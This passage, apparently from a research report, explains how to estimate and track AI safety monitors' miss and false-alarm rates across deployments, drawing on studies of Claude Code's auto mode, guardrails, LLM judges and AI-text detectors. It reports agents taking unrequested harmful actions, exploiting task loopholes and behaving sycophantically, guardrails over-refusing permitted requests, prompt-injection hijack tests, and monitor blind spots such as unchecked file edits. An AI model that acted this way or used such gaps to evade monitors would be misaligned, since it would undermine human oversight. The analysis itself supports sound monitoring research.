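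Audits work much better when misses are common. In a hypothetical example by Chang and Zhang, AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 conference papers to human experts. A random audit of 192 of the remaining 800 papers estimates how many of those 800 are good, to within about 50. That margin is useful if the AI reviewers missed 150 good papers, but it would be useless for a monitor that missed 10 bad sessions.

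### Putting labels where misses are likelier

A company can find more misses with 500 labels if it uses the monitor's scores to choose which silent sessions to read. If the invented monitor's scores follow the standard model, the 500 highest-scoring silent sessions contain about 6 of its 10 misses, while a random 500 would contain 0.5 on average. Reading only the top 500 would still leave out the other 4 misses, so the measured hit rate would be too high, at about 87%.

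Stratified sampling divides the silent sessions into groups, takes a random sample from each and scales each result up to the size of its group. Importance sampling gives every session its own chance of selection. To avoid bias, it weights each miss by the inverse of that chance, so a miss five times as likely to be selected as in a random sample counts one fifth as much. The table shows the typical error in the estimated number of misses when the true number is 10.

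| How reviewers choose 500 silent sessions | Standard error of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|
| At random | 14 |
| 110 from the top 500 by score, 390 from the rest | 11 |
| 400 from the top 500 by score, 100 from the rest | 19 |
| Importance sampling with the best probabilities | 8 |

The third design finds the most misses but gives the worst estimate. Each miss among the 100 sessions from the low-scoring group stands for about 93 others, so a single discovery changes the estimate greatly. Importance sampling works best when each session's chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the probability that it is bad. With this rule, 500 labels are as informative as about 1,300 random ones. The gain is limited because the monitor's score is a poor guide to its worst misses, the bad sessions that it scores lowest. A second monitor that relies on different evidence could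 be a better guide.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two methods in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide the cases into groups and allocate labels to each group in proportion to its size. Within a group, they select cases with a probability proportional to a power of a guide score, such as the classifier's uncertainty. They tested this on six data sets by estimating the classifier's overall error rate. An efficiency of 2 in the table means random sampling would need about twice as many labels for the same precision.

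| Data | Error rate | Labels | Stratified sampling | Importance sampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Industrial classifier | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Credit default | 18.9% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

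The gains were largest for the two classifiers with error rates below 1%, which is encouraging for monitors. But a guide score that works for a classifier's overall errors may work less well for a monitor's misses alone. On the breast cancer data, the guide score was so poor that importance sampling alone did worse than random sampling, though it did better than random sampling once groups were added. On another set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, adding groups lowered the efficiency of importance sampling from 3.44 to 2.20.

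Marsigli and Lopez de Haro also derive when a guide score stops helping. Each error gets a weight equal to its chance of selection in a random sample divided by its chance under the guide score. Within the groups, the guide score helps only if the errors' average weight is below 1. For example, if the guide score makes nine of ten errors 10 times as likely to be selected and the other a tenth as likely, the weights are 0.1 for the nine and 10 for the other. The average is 1.09, so the guide score is slightly worse than random selection. A company can limit this risk by setting a minimum chance of selection for every session. If every session is at least half as likely to be selected as in a random sample, no weight can exceed 2.

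Sampling the monitor's outputs also misses anything that never reached the monitor. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, studied the security rules that developers write for coding agents. A program extracted possible rules by searching for words such as "never", and a language model sorted them into three groups. Two security practitioners then labelled 60 from each group, and Yan weighted the results by the groups' true sizes. These labels could not reveal rules that the word search had missed, so one practitioner also read 50 complete files and found that the search had captured only 66% of the rules. The equivalent for a monitor is traffic outside its coverage, which *How we monitor internal coding agents* puts at less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. That could still be several times the share of records that triggered alerts.

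### When the labels are wrong

So far, we have assumed that the reviewers' labels are correct. Now suppose that a reviewer recognises 90% of bad sessions and wrongly labels 1% of harmless ones as bad, and that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. The table shows the rates that the company would measure from this reviewer's labels.

| | True rate | Measured on 50 bad and 9,950 harmless sessions | Measured on 5,000 bad and 5,000 harmless sessions |
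|---|---|---|---|
| H | 80% | 26% | 79% |
| F | 2% | 2.0% | 9.2% |

In the realistic mix, the reviewer correctly labels 45 bad sessions but also labels about 100 harmless ones as bad. The monitor correctly leaves nearly all of those 100 unflagged, and each of these counts as a miss. In the balanced set, H is almost right, but the reviewer labels 500 bad sessions as harmless. The monitor correctly flags 400 of them, but these count as false alarms, which lowers the measured weight of an alert from 40 to about 9.

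Labelling errors can also make a monitor look better than it is, if the reviewer and monitor tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad sessions, and a reviewer recognises 90% of the bad sessions it flags but only half of those it misses. Even with no other errors, the reviewer would measure a hit rate of 36/41, or 88%. Shared mistakes are more likely if reviewers see the monitor's verdict first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Reviewers should therefore label sessions without knowing whether the monitor flagged them, as Yan's two practitioners did with the language model's answers.

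If reviewers make mistakes independently, having several of them label each case removes most of the mistakes. A majority vote among three reviewers like the one in the table raises the measured H in the realistic mix from 26% to about 76%. Adjudication, in which an experienced reviewer decides the cases that others disagree on, takes less reviewer time. In the audit of 500 silent sessions, a second reading of anything labelled bad is especially worthwhile, because one harmless session labelled bad would add about 20 to the estimated number of misses.

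Neither method helps if the reviewers all make the same mistake. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of those on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. In most audits, far fewer than 10% of sessions are bad, so reviewers could miss many of them without disagreeing.

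Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, which mixes in images with known answers and gives people feedback on them. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout. When their share of the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. In other conditions, people gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The researchers used the images with known answers to correct each person's probabilities, averaged nine people's answers and corrected the average again. With 20% cancerous cells in the feedback images, this reduced the miss rate to about 9%, and the false alarm rate was about 3%. Averaging nine yes-or-no answers gave a miss rate of 28%.

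A company could likewise mix known bad sessions into its audit and give reviewers feedback on them. This would also show how many bad sessions the reviewers miss, which the company cannot learn by rereading only the sessions they labelled bad.

Some disagreements remain because the definition of a bad session is unclear. The Transluce study had its judge mark a case as a "tough call" if repeated judgements would split about evenly. A company could calculate H with and without such cases to see how much they change it. The choice of definition can affect an estimate more than sampling error does. Yan estimated that 4.4% of the extracted security rules had a matching built-in control under the strictest definition, with a 95% interval of 2.6% to 6.7%, but about 16% under the loosest. Labelling more rules would have narrowed the interval around each figure without showing which definition to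 use.

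## Why do a monitor's error rates differ between deployments?

Even a precise estimate based on good labels describes only the deployment where the company ran its trials. When the company uses the monitor elsewhere, four things can change: the base rate, the monitor's criterion, the mix of cases, and the monitor or the monitored model itself.

The table applies three of these changes to the invented company's monitor, one at a time. For the change in the mix of cases, suppose that 40 of the 50 bad sessions are blatant and 10 are subtle, and that the monitor catches 90% of the blatant ones and 40% of the subtle ones. Suppose also that a tenth of the harmless sessions look risky, for example because a user has authorised a large deletion, and that the monitor flags 11% of these and 1% of the rest. These figures give the usual H of 0.80 and F of 0.02. In the harder mix, half of the bad sessions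 are subtle and half of the harmless ones look risky.

| Change | H | F | d' | Weight of an alert | Weight of silence | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 40 | 0.20 | 17% |
| Base rate ten times as high | 0.80 | 0.02 | 2.9 | 40 | 0.20 | 68% |
| Threshold lowered to the midpoint | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.9 | 13 | 0.08 | 6% |
| Harder mix of cases | 0.65 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 11 | 0.37 | 5% |

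A different base rate changes only the predictive values. A different criterion moves H and F in the same direction without changing d'. A different mix of cases can change H, F and d', even though the monitor treats each kind of session as before. Replacing the monitor or the monitored model can change any of these quantities, so no single row could represent it.

Reviewers who read only alerts would struggle to tell the lower threshold from the harder mix, because only about one alert in 20 is real in both cases. But the monitor misses about 4 bad sessions with the lower threshold and about 18 with the harder mix. The lower threshold therefore makes the absence of an alert more reassuring, while the harder mix makes it less so.

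The criterion c can also change while the threshold stays fixed. If the monitor gives every session in a new deployment, bad or harmless, a slightly higher suspicion score, H and F both rise as though someone had lowered the threshold. The criterion changes because c measures the threshold's position relative to the average scores of bad and harmless sessions, and both averages have risen.

Data from Anthropic on Claude Code may show the effect of a different base rate. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. A severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the pipeline's error rates for such sessions were the same in both modes, then the odds of a session containing such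 an action, before any flagging, were about 2.7 times as high under manual approval as in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may use each for different work, so the pipeline's error rates could differ too.

### One classifier, very different miss rates

Auto mode has missed between about 6% and 81% of bad actions in different tests. In Anthropic's test in March 2026, it missed about 6% of synthetic data leaks and 17% of real overeager actions, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode on requests where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope or level of risk was not. Its 128 prompts covered four kinds of software maintenance, such as deleting old branches of code or cancelling jobs, and led to 253 actions that changed something.

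BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the total counts. The split in the table follows from the rates Ji and colleagues report.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked the action | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| Classifier never saw the action | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

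Auto mode as a whole missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones, or 19.8%. The classifier never saw 51 of the 115 missed actions, so auto mode would have missed 36% of the unsafe actions in this test even with a perfect classifier. Anthropic lets agents edit files inside the project folder without a check, because developers can review such edits through version control. In one of the four kinds of task, agents often edited files when the usual command-line tool was unavailable, and auto mode missed 93% of the unsafe actions there.

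A monitor's coverage depends on which tools agents use in a deployment. If the monitor never checked an action, the lack of an alert has a weight of exactly 1, meaning it is no evidence about the action either way. Reviewers therefore need to know which actions without alerts the monitor checked.

The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did check. It blocked 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the harmless ones, which gives a d' of about zero (standard error about 0.2), compared with about 3.6 in the March test. On these ambiguous requests, a reviewer could not use a block to judge whether the action was unsafe.

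The mix of cases can explain most of this difference. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier misjudged consent, and Ji and colleagues built their whole test around unclear permission. Suppose the classifier catches 89% of clearly dangerous actions and 30% of ambiguous ones. If a tenth of the bad actions in ordinary work are ambiguous, it catches about 83% of all bad actions there, as in March. In a test where every bad action is ambiguous, it catches 30%. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the gap to a fundamentally different workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

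The harmless actions differ just as much. Most of an ordinary agent's work looks nothing like a dangerous command, so a false-alarm rate of 0.4% is plausible for that work. In the ambiguous test, the harmless actions closely resembled the unsafe ones. BestHub reports that the false-alarm rate rose from 9% on low-risk prompts to 35% on high-risk ones. With the same classifier, a company whose agents mostly work on production systems could therefore see many more false alarms than one whose agents write new code.

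Differences in labeling may also account for part of the gap. In March, the overeager actions were ones that people had objected to. According to BestHub, the stress test's labels came from Claude Opus acting as a judge, with some checks by people. Two careful judges could disagree about which actions are unsafe when permission is unclear.

Anthropic published better results in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository was public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about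 half of the attacks the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The extra information should have raised d', but this can't be confirmed from the miss rates alone, and Anthropic does not report the false-alarm rate before and after the change. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.4%, d' rose from about 3.8 to 4.1. If it rose to about 0.9%, a lower threshold could explain the entire fall in misses. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

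### When the base rate and the mix change together

A medical test's error rates depend on the patients being tested, which is called the spectrum effect. In *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower hit and false-alarm rates where the disease is rarer. The hit rate is lower partly because people in a screening programme tend to have less advanced disease than hospital patients, and less advanced disease is harder to detect.

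Correcting for the base rate alone may not be enough. Suppose the invented company switches to a better-behaved agent, and in every 10,000 sessions the blatant bad ones fall from 40 to 4 and the subtle ones from 10 to 8. The base rate falls from 0.5% to 0.12%. The monitor still catches 90% of the blatant sessions and 40% of the subtle ones, but its overall hit rate falls from 80% to 57% because most of the remaining bad sessions are subtle. A company that adjusted only for the base rate would expect two or three misses, but there would be about five.

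Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, reserve the term "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratios change as well. For a yes-or-no monitor, the weights of an alert and of silence together determine H and F, so any change in H or F must change at least one of the weights, though it may leave the other unchanged. If H fell from 0.80 to 0.40 and F from 0.02 to 0.01, an alert would keep its weight of 40, while the weight of silence would rise from 0.20 to 0.61. Reviewers could go on treating alerts as before, but silence should reassure them much less.

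The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, shows how large these differences can be. It predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developer, the medical records company Epic, reported an AUROC with a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies, covering 922,754 people or hospital stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65. In the standard model, this means d' fell from between 1.0 and 1.3 to about 0.5.

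The average combines very different results from different hospitals. The meta-analysis reports a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, so chance explains almost none of the variation. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the model found values from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The studies in the meta-analysis also used three different alert thresholds, so their hit rates would have differed even if the model had ranked patients equally well everywhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites one result for admitted patients in which the hit rate was 33% and only 12% of alerts were correct.

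Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. These are much better, but they still correspond to d' values of about 1.3 to 2.0, and few of the alerts were correct. The study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients.

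The error rates of AI guardrails, which decide whether an agent may carry out an action, can vary widely between kinds of case. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard on two sets of requests in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. The first set contained 160 written scenarios that described who had authorised an operation, and the guardrail judged all of them correctly. The second contained 1,215 requests from access-control systems, where permission can follow indirectly from someone's role. The guardrail wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests in this set, a false-alarm rate of 23%. In one case it refused someone access to an expense report that she had submitted herself, because it missed the chain of rules that gave her permission. A company that had tested the guardrail only on the written scenarios would have expected almost no false alarms.

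### What moves the criterion

Companies can change a monitor's criterion deliberately. Those that use auto mode can edit the list of systems the classifier trusts, the kinds of action it should block and the exceptions it should allow. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. A company that adds its own servers to the list will get fewer false alarms but may miss more cases of an agent sending data to those servers without permission. So two companies that use auto mode may have monitors with different error rates, and Anthropic's published figures may not describe either of them.

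The criterion can also move because the monitored agent describes its work differently. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements. In each of 19 tasks, the recommended restaurant either met every requirement or violated exactly one, and on-screen customer reviews always revealed the violation. The researchers varied only the account of how the assistant had reached its answer: no account, a short one, a detailed one that went through each requirement, or a detailed one in which the assistant also claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the claim of double-checking was false.

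The table shows the pooled results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

| Account shown | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

More detail made the models reject more correct recommendations, but they still caught nearly all the wrong ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the criterion changed and sensitivity (d') did not. The evidence for the change in criterion is strong, but the evidence that d' stayed the same is weaker because the hit rate was already close to its maximum. The models missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations without an account and none with a detailed one. If they had still missed four with the detailed account, d' would have fallen to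 about 1.9. The results therefore rule out a large loss of sensitivity on these easy errors, but not a small one.

The effect varied greatly between models. The false-alarm rate of Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b rose from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, while the rates of two Claude Opus models rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%. Naming the restaurant in each review reduced false alarms for every model, but for three of the five, false alarms still rose with the amount of detail. The confidence ratings of qwen3-next-80b would not have helped anyone spot these errors, since they averaged 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

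If a company's new agent writes longer accounts of its work, its monitor could raise more false alarms even if the agent behaves no worse. Anthropic's classifier avoids this problem because it reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left the explanations out mainly so that an agent could not use them to mislead the classifier. It also tried removing the user's messages, which produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

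A monitor's error rates also depend on its instructions. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared a prompt that asked only for a yes-or-no verdict with one that also asked for quoted evidence of any misbehaviour. For open violations of safety rules or permissions, asking for evidence reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit a user or a hint. Yang and colleagues suggest that this kind of misbehaviour is often spread across a response, which leaves no single passage to quote.

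### When the monitor is a different model

AutoMonitor-Bench also shows that error rates depend heavily on which model does the monitoring. It contains 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. Across 22 language models, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as widely.

Models with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. But some models did worse than others on both measures, which could not happen if the models differed only in criterion. So a company that replaces its monitor can expect both sensitivity (d') and criterion (c) to change, and it cannot predict the new false-alarm rate from the new miss rate.

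Further training can improve a monitor on one kind of case and make it worse on another. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to recognise insecure code. Its miss rate fell from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but it then missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model exploited a loophole in its task. When they trained the same model on sycophancy instead, it missed few cases of almost every kind of misbehaviour, but mostly because it had become more likely to flag any case, and its false-alarm rates were between 64% and 93%.

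Even the format of a monitor's output can change its measured error rates. Jing and colleagues asked another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to judge 80 forbidden and 80 permitted operations and to set out its reasons in a fixed structure. The software often could not read the answer, and in those cases it blocked the operation. It blocked all 80 forbidden operations, although the model had refused only 22 of them, and it also blocked 70 of the 80 permitted operations. When the researchers forced the output into a readable format, the software still blocked every forbidden operation but only 9 permitted ones. The false-alarm rate fell from 88% to 11%, even though the model had no new information about permissions. In repeated runs with more random output, the repaired version let through up to six forbidden operations.

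### When the monitored model is replaced

Some monitors learn what normal behaviour looks like and flag departures from it. A new agent can make such a monitor useless, because the agent's normal behaviour may differ from what the monitor learned. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes such a monitor, built to detect agents that repeat themselves, drift off their task or make a series of errors. It learns only from successful runs, using simple measurements of each step, such as the wording of the output and which tool the agent called.

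Dubey trained the monitor on runs by one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and then used it on another, Llama-3.1-8B, with matching tasks, tools and artificially introduced failures. The AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, and the monitor raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Moving the threshold could have reduced the false alarms but not improved the AUROC, so the monitor had to learn the new model's normal behaviour. After Dubey retrained it on healthy runs by the Llama model, the AUROC was 0.89.

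On 1,882 agent runs from another project, Dubey's monitor had an AUROC of 0.75, so it still ranked failures above healthy runs fairly well. But it caught only 4.8% of failures at a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs. The monitor accumulates evidence over several steps, and 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of the first error. It caught 51% of the failures that continued for at least nine steps after the error. Longer tasks give the monitor more evidence, so its hit rate depends on how long agents keep working after an error.

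Fixed checks transferred much better. Dubey wrote a program that recalculates totals from the data an agent received and checks whether the agent made every required call. Without any adjustment, it caught all 110 failures by the Llama model and flagged none of the model's 10 healthy runs. Such a check does not depend on an agent's style, but it works only for errors someone can define in advance.

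Detectors of AI-written text face the same problem each time a new language model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) used 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on rewrites by a company's earlier models, set the threshold to flag 1% of human-written abstracts, and tested them on rewrites by that company's next model.

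For 18 of the 20 new models, the detectors still caught more than 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 27% of GPT-5's rewrites and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, although they had caught 99% of those by Meta's previous model, Llama 4. The human abstracts and the false-alarm limit did not change, so the drop from 99% to 4% corresponds to a fall in d' from about 4.7 to 0.6.

A detector's age did not reliably predict these failures. One trained only on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of rewrites by the much later Qwen3.8, while one trained on GPT-4 caught less than 1% of those by GPT-5 and each later OpenAI model. Detectors trained on OpenAI's newest models missed nearly everything by GPT-4, so an update can also make a detector worse at recognising older models. Vocabulary was a better predictor than age, because detection carried over less well between two models the more the word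 frequencies in their rewrites differed, with a rank correlation of −0.85.

Covering every model at once did not remove the problem. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 specialised detectors side by side. Together, the detectors caught nearly all the rewrites but flagged 12% of human abstracts, because each one added some false alarms. A single detector trained on a mixture of all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

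Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram, a commercial detector that some journals and conferences use. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, and the share of AI rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 80% for Muse-Glimmer. Because false alarms are so rare, a flag is strong evidence of AI rewriting with either model. If the model authors might have used is GPT-5, the absence of a flag has a weight of about 0.07, which is strong evidence that a person wrote the text, but if it is Muse-Glimmer, the weight is 0.8, which is almost no evidence. If authors switched to Muse-Glimmer, an editor could still trust Pangram's flags but would learn very little from their absence.

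Changing the monitored model can also make a monitor look better or worse than it is. For Anthropic, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.8% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the automatic review in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But the attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode, which left almost nothing for auto mode's classifier to catch. Without automatic review, they succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time, so the review seems to have stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The test therefore gives a rough hit rate for OpenAI's monitor but almost no information about Anthropic's.

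## How can an estimate be made for a new deployment and kept current?

When a company starts using its monitor in a new deployment, it has labelled trials from older deployments and soon has a count of new alerts, but usually has few or no new labels. The conclusions it can draw depend on how far it assumes that the old error rates still apply.

### If only the base rate has changed

Suppose that H and F are the same as before. The flag rate, which is the share of all cases that the monitor flags, then reveals the new base rate p, because every alert is either a hit or a false alarm:

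flag rate = pH + (1 − p)F

p = (flag rate − F) / (H − F)

Rogan and Gladen gave this correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease.

Suppose the invented monitor, with an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.02, flags 500 of the first 10,000 sessions in a new deployment. The formula gives a base rate of 0.03/0.78, or 3.8%. On that estimate, about 385 sessions are bad and 62% of the alerts are real. But if F has risen to 0.05, the monitor would raise the same 500 alerts even with no bad sessions. The flag rate is the same in both cases, but reviewers can distinguish them by reading a few alerts. If 62% of the alerts were real, the chance that five picked at random were all false would be less than 1%.

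Even if F hasn't changed, the company knows it only roughly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that judge other models' answers, and give a formula for its uncertainty. With q for the flag rate and n for the number of unlabelled cases:

variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²F(1 − F)/N_harmless + p²H(1 − H)/N_bad] / (H − F)²

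Suppose the company has 10,000 unlabelled sessions from its original deployment, where the base rate is 0.5%, along with 1,000 harmless trials and 50 bad ones. The standard error of its base-rate estimate is then 0.6 percentage points, which is larger than the base rate. The harmless trials account for 89% of the variance and the bad ones for less than 1%. With 10,000 harmless trials, the standard error falls to 0.27 points. A company that wants to know the base rate should therefore collect more harmless trials, even though it needs bad ones to estimate how much weight to give the absence of an alert.

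A COVID-19 survey shows what can happen when researchers underestimate this uncertainty. In April 2020, a team tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus. Fifty of them, or 1.5%, tested positive, and after adjusting for who had taken part, the team estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. The test had given two false positives on 401 samples known to be negative, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, so all 50 positive results could have been false. Without adjusting for who took part, they got a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the share infected.

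The correction can also give a negative base rate. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists this as one of the correction's two main problems. If the invented monitor flagged only 1% of sessions, the estimated base rate would be −1.3%. With 10,000 sessions, this is too low to be chance, so the company could conclude that F is lower in the new deployment than in the old one.

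### When reused error rates reverse a comparison

Lee and colleagues show that the correction is still unbiased when the base rate changes, provided the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect answers stay the same. They also tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With human labels for a random tenth of the comparisons, the correction brought the bias of the judge's estimates close to zero for all six models. But the labelled comparisons came from the same data, so the test provides little evidence about whether error rates carry over to new data.

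Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that directly. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered exam questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Fiedler measured the judge's quality by Youden's J, which equals H − F and is zero for a judge that cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones. On biology questions, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. The table shows the results of using the judge to compare the two models' accuracy.

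| Biology questions | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Gemma was slightly better, but the estimate corrected with shared error rates put it far behind, and the interval excluded the true value. The correction made the judge's mistake worse because it divides by H − F. When H − F is 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes about 11 points in the estimate. Using separate error rates removed most of the bias, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

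Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between models before sharing error rates, but passing this check is not enough. On mathematics questions, the judge's J did not differ significantly between the two models. Gemma was actually 0.3 points more accurate, but the shared correction put it 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

A company that compares two agents by their flag rates takes the same risk. Suppose the invented monitor flags 5% of one agent's sessions and 3% of another's. With the usual error rates, the base rates are 3.8% and 1.3%, so the first agent's looks about three times as high. But if the first agent's style raises F to 4.5% for its sessions, its base rate is only about 0.7%, which is lower than the second agent's.

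### If the new deployment resembles the old ones

A more cautious assumption is that error rates vary between deployments and that the new deployment's rates will differ from the others' in the same way. Medical researchers use a bivariate random-effects model for this, often named after Reitsma. The model gives each deployment its own H and F. Their log-odds, such as ln[H/(1 − H)], follow bell curves across deployments, and the model also estimates how closely H and F vary together.

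Reviews of medical tests usually report only the average rates, which can be misleading, according to Riley, Ahmed and colleagues (2015) in *Summarising and validating test accuracy results across multiple studies*. They analysed 11 studies of one brand of ear thermometer, all with the same threshold for fever and the same reference measurement. The thermometer's hit rate ranged from 26% to 97% across the studies. The average was 65%, with a 95% interval of 51% to 77%, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of children was 21% to 94%. At the average false-alarm rate of 2%, a normal reading could therefore multiply the odds of fever by as little as 0.06 or as much as 0.8, approximately.

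On the log-odds scale, the prediction interval is:

average ± t × √(τ² + variance of the average)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true rates between deployments. The multiplier t depends on the number of past deployments, k, and comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Suppose a company has measured its monitor's hit rate precisely in five deployments and found 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The prediction interval for the sixth is 24% to 98%, much wider than the observed range. With 20 past deployments and the same average and spread, the interval would be 45% to 94%. With only three, t is 12.7, and the interval would cover almost every possible hit rate.

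Gelman and Carpenter faced this problem with a later version of the antibody study, which included 13 trials of the test's false-alarm rate but only three of its hit rate. When their model allowed the hit rate to vary widely between trials, the interval for the share of residents infected was 0 to 16%. With only three trials, they could not rule out that the test had missed nearly every infection in this survey. When they instead assumed that hit rates vary little between trials, the interval narrowed to between 0.1% and 2.1%. That assumption is reasonable for a laboratory test but would be hard to defend for an AI monitor, given how widely the hit rate of the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode varied between tests.

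A reviewer in the new deployment needs a single weight for an alert, which is again the expected H divided by the expected F. Suppose H is 83% everywhere, and F is 0.4% in nine deployments out of ten and 20% in the tenth. The expected F is then 2.4%, so an alert's weight is about 35, compared with about 207 if F were 0.4% everywhere, while the weight of silence hardly changes.

In this example, an alert's true weight is about 207 in nine of the deployments and 4 in the tenth. It is not 35 in any of them, so the company should find out quickly which kind of deployment it has. If nearly all actions are harmless and the monitor flags none of the first 20, the chance that the deployment is like the tenth falls from 10% to about 0.1%, and the weight of the next alert rises to about 194. If the monitor flags the first action and a reviewer finds it harmless, that chance rises to 85%, and the next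 alert should get a weight of only about 5.

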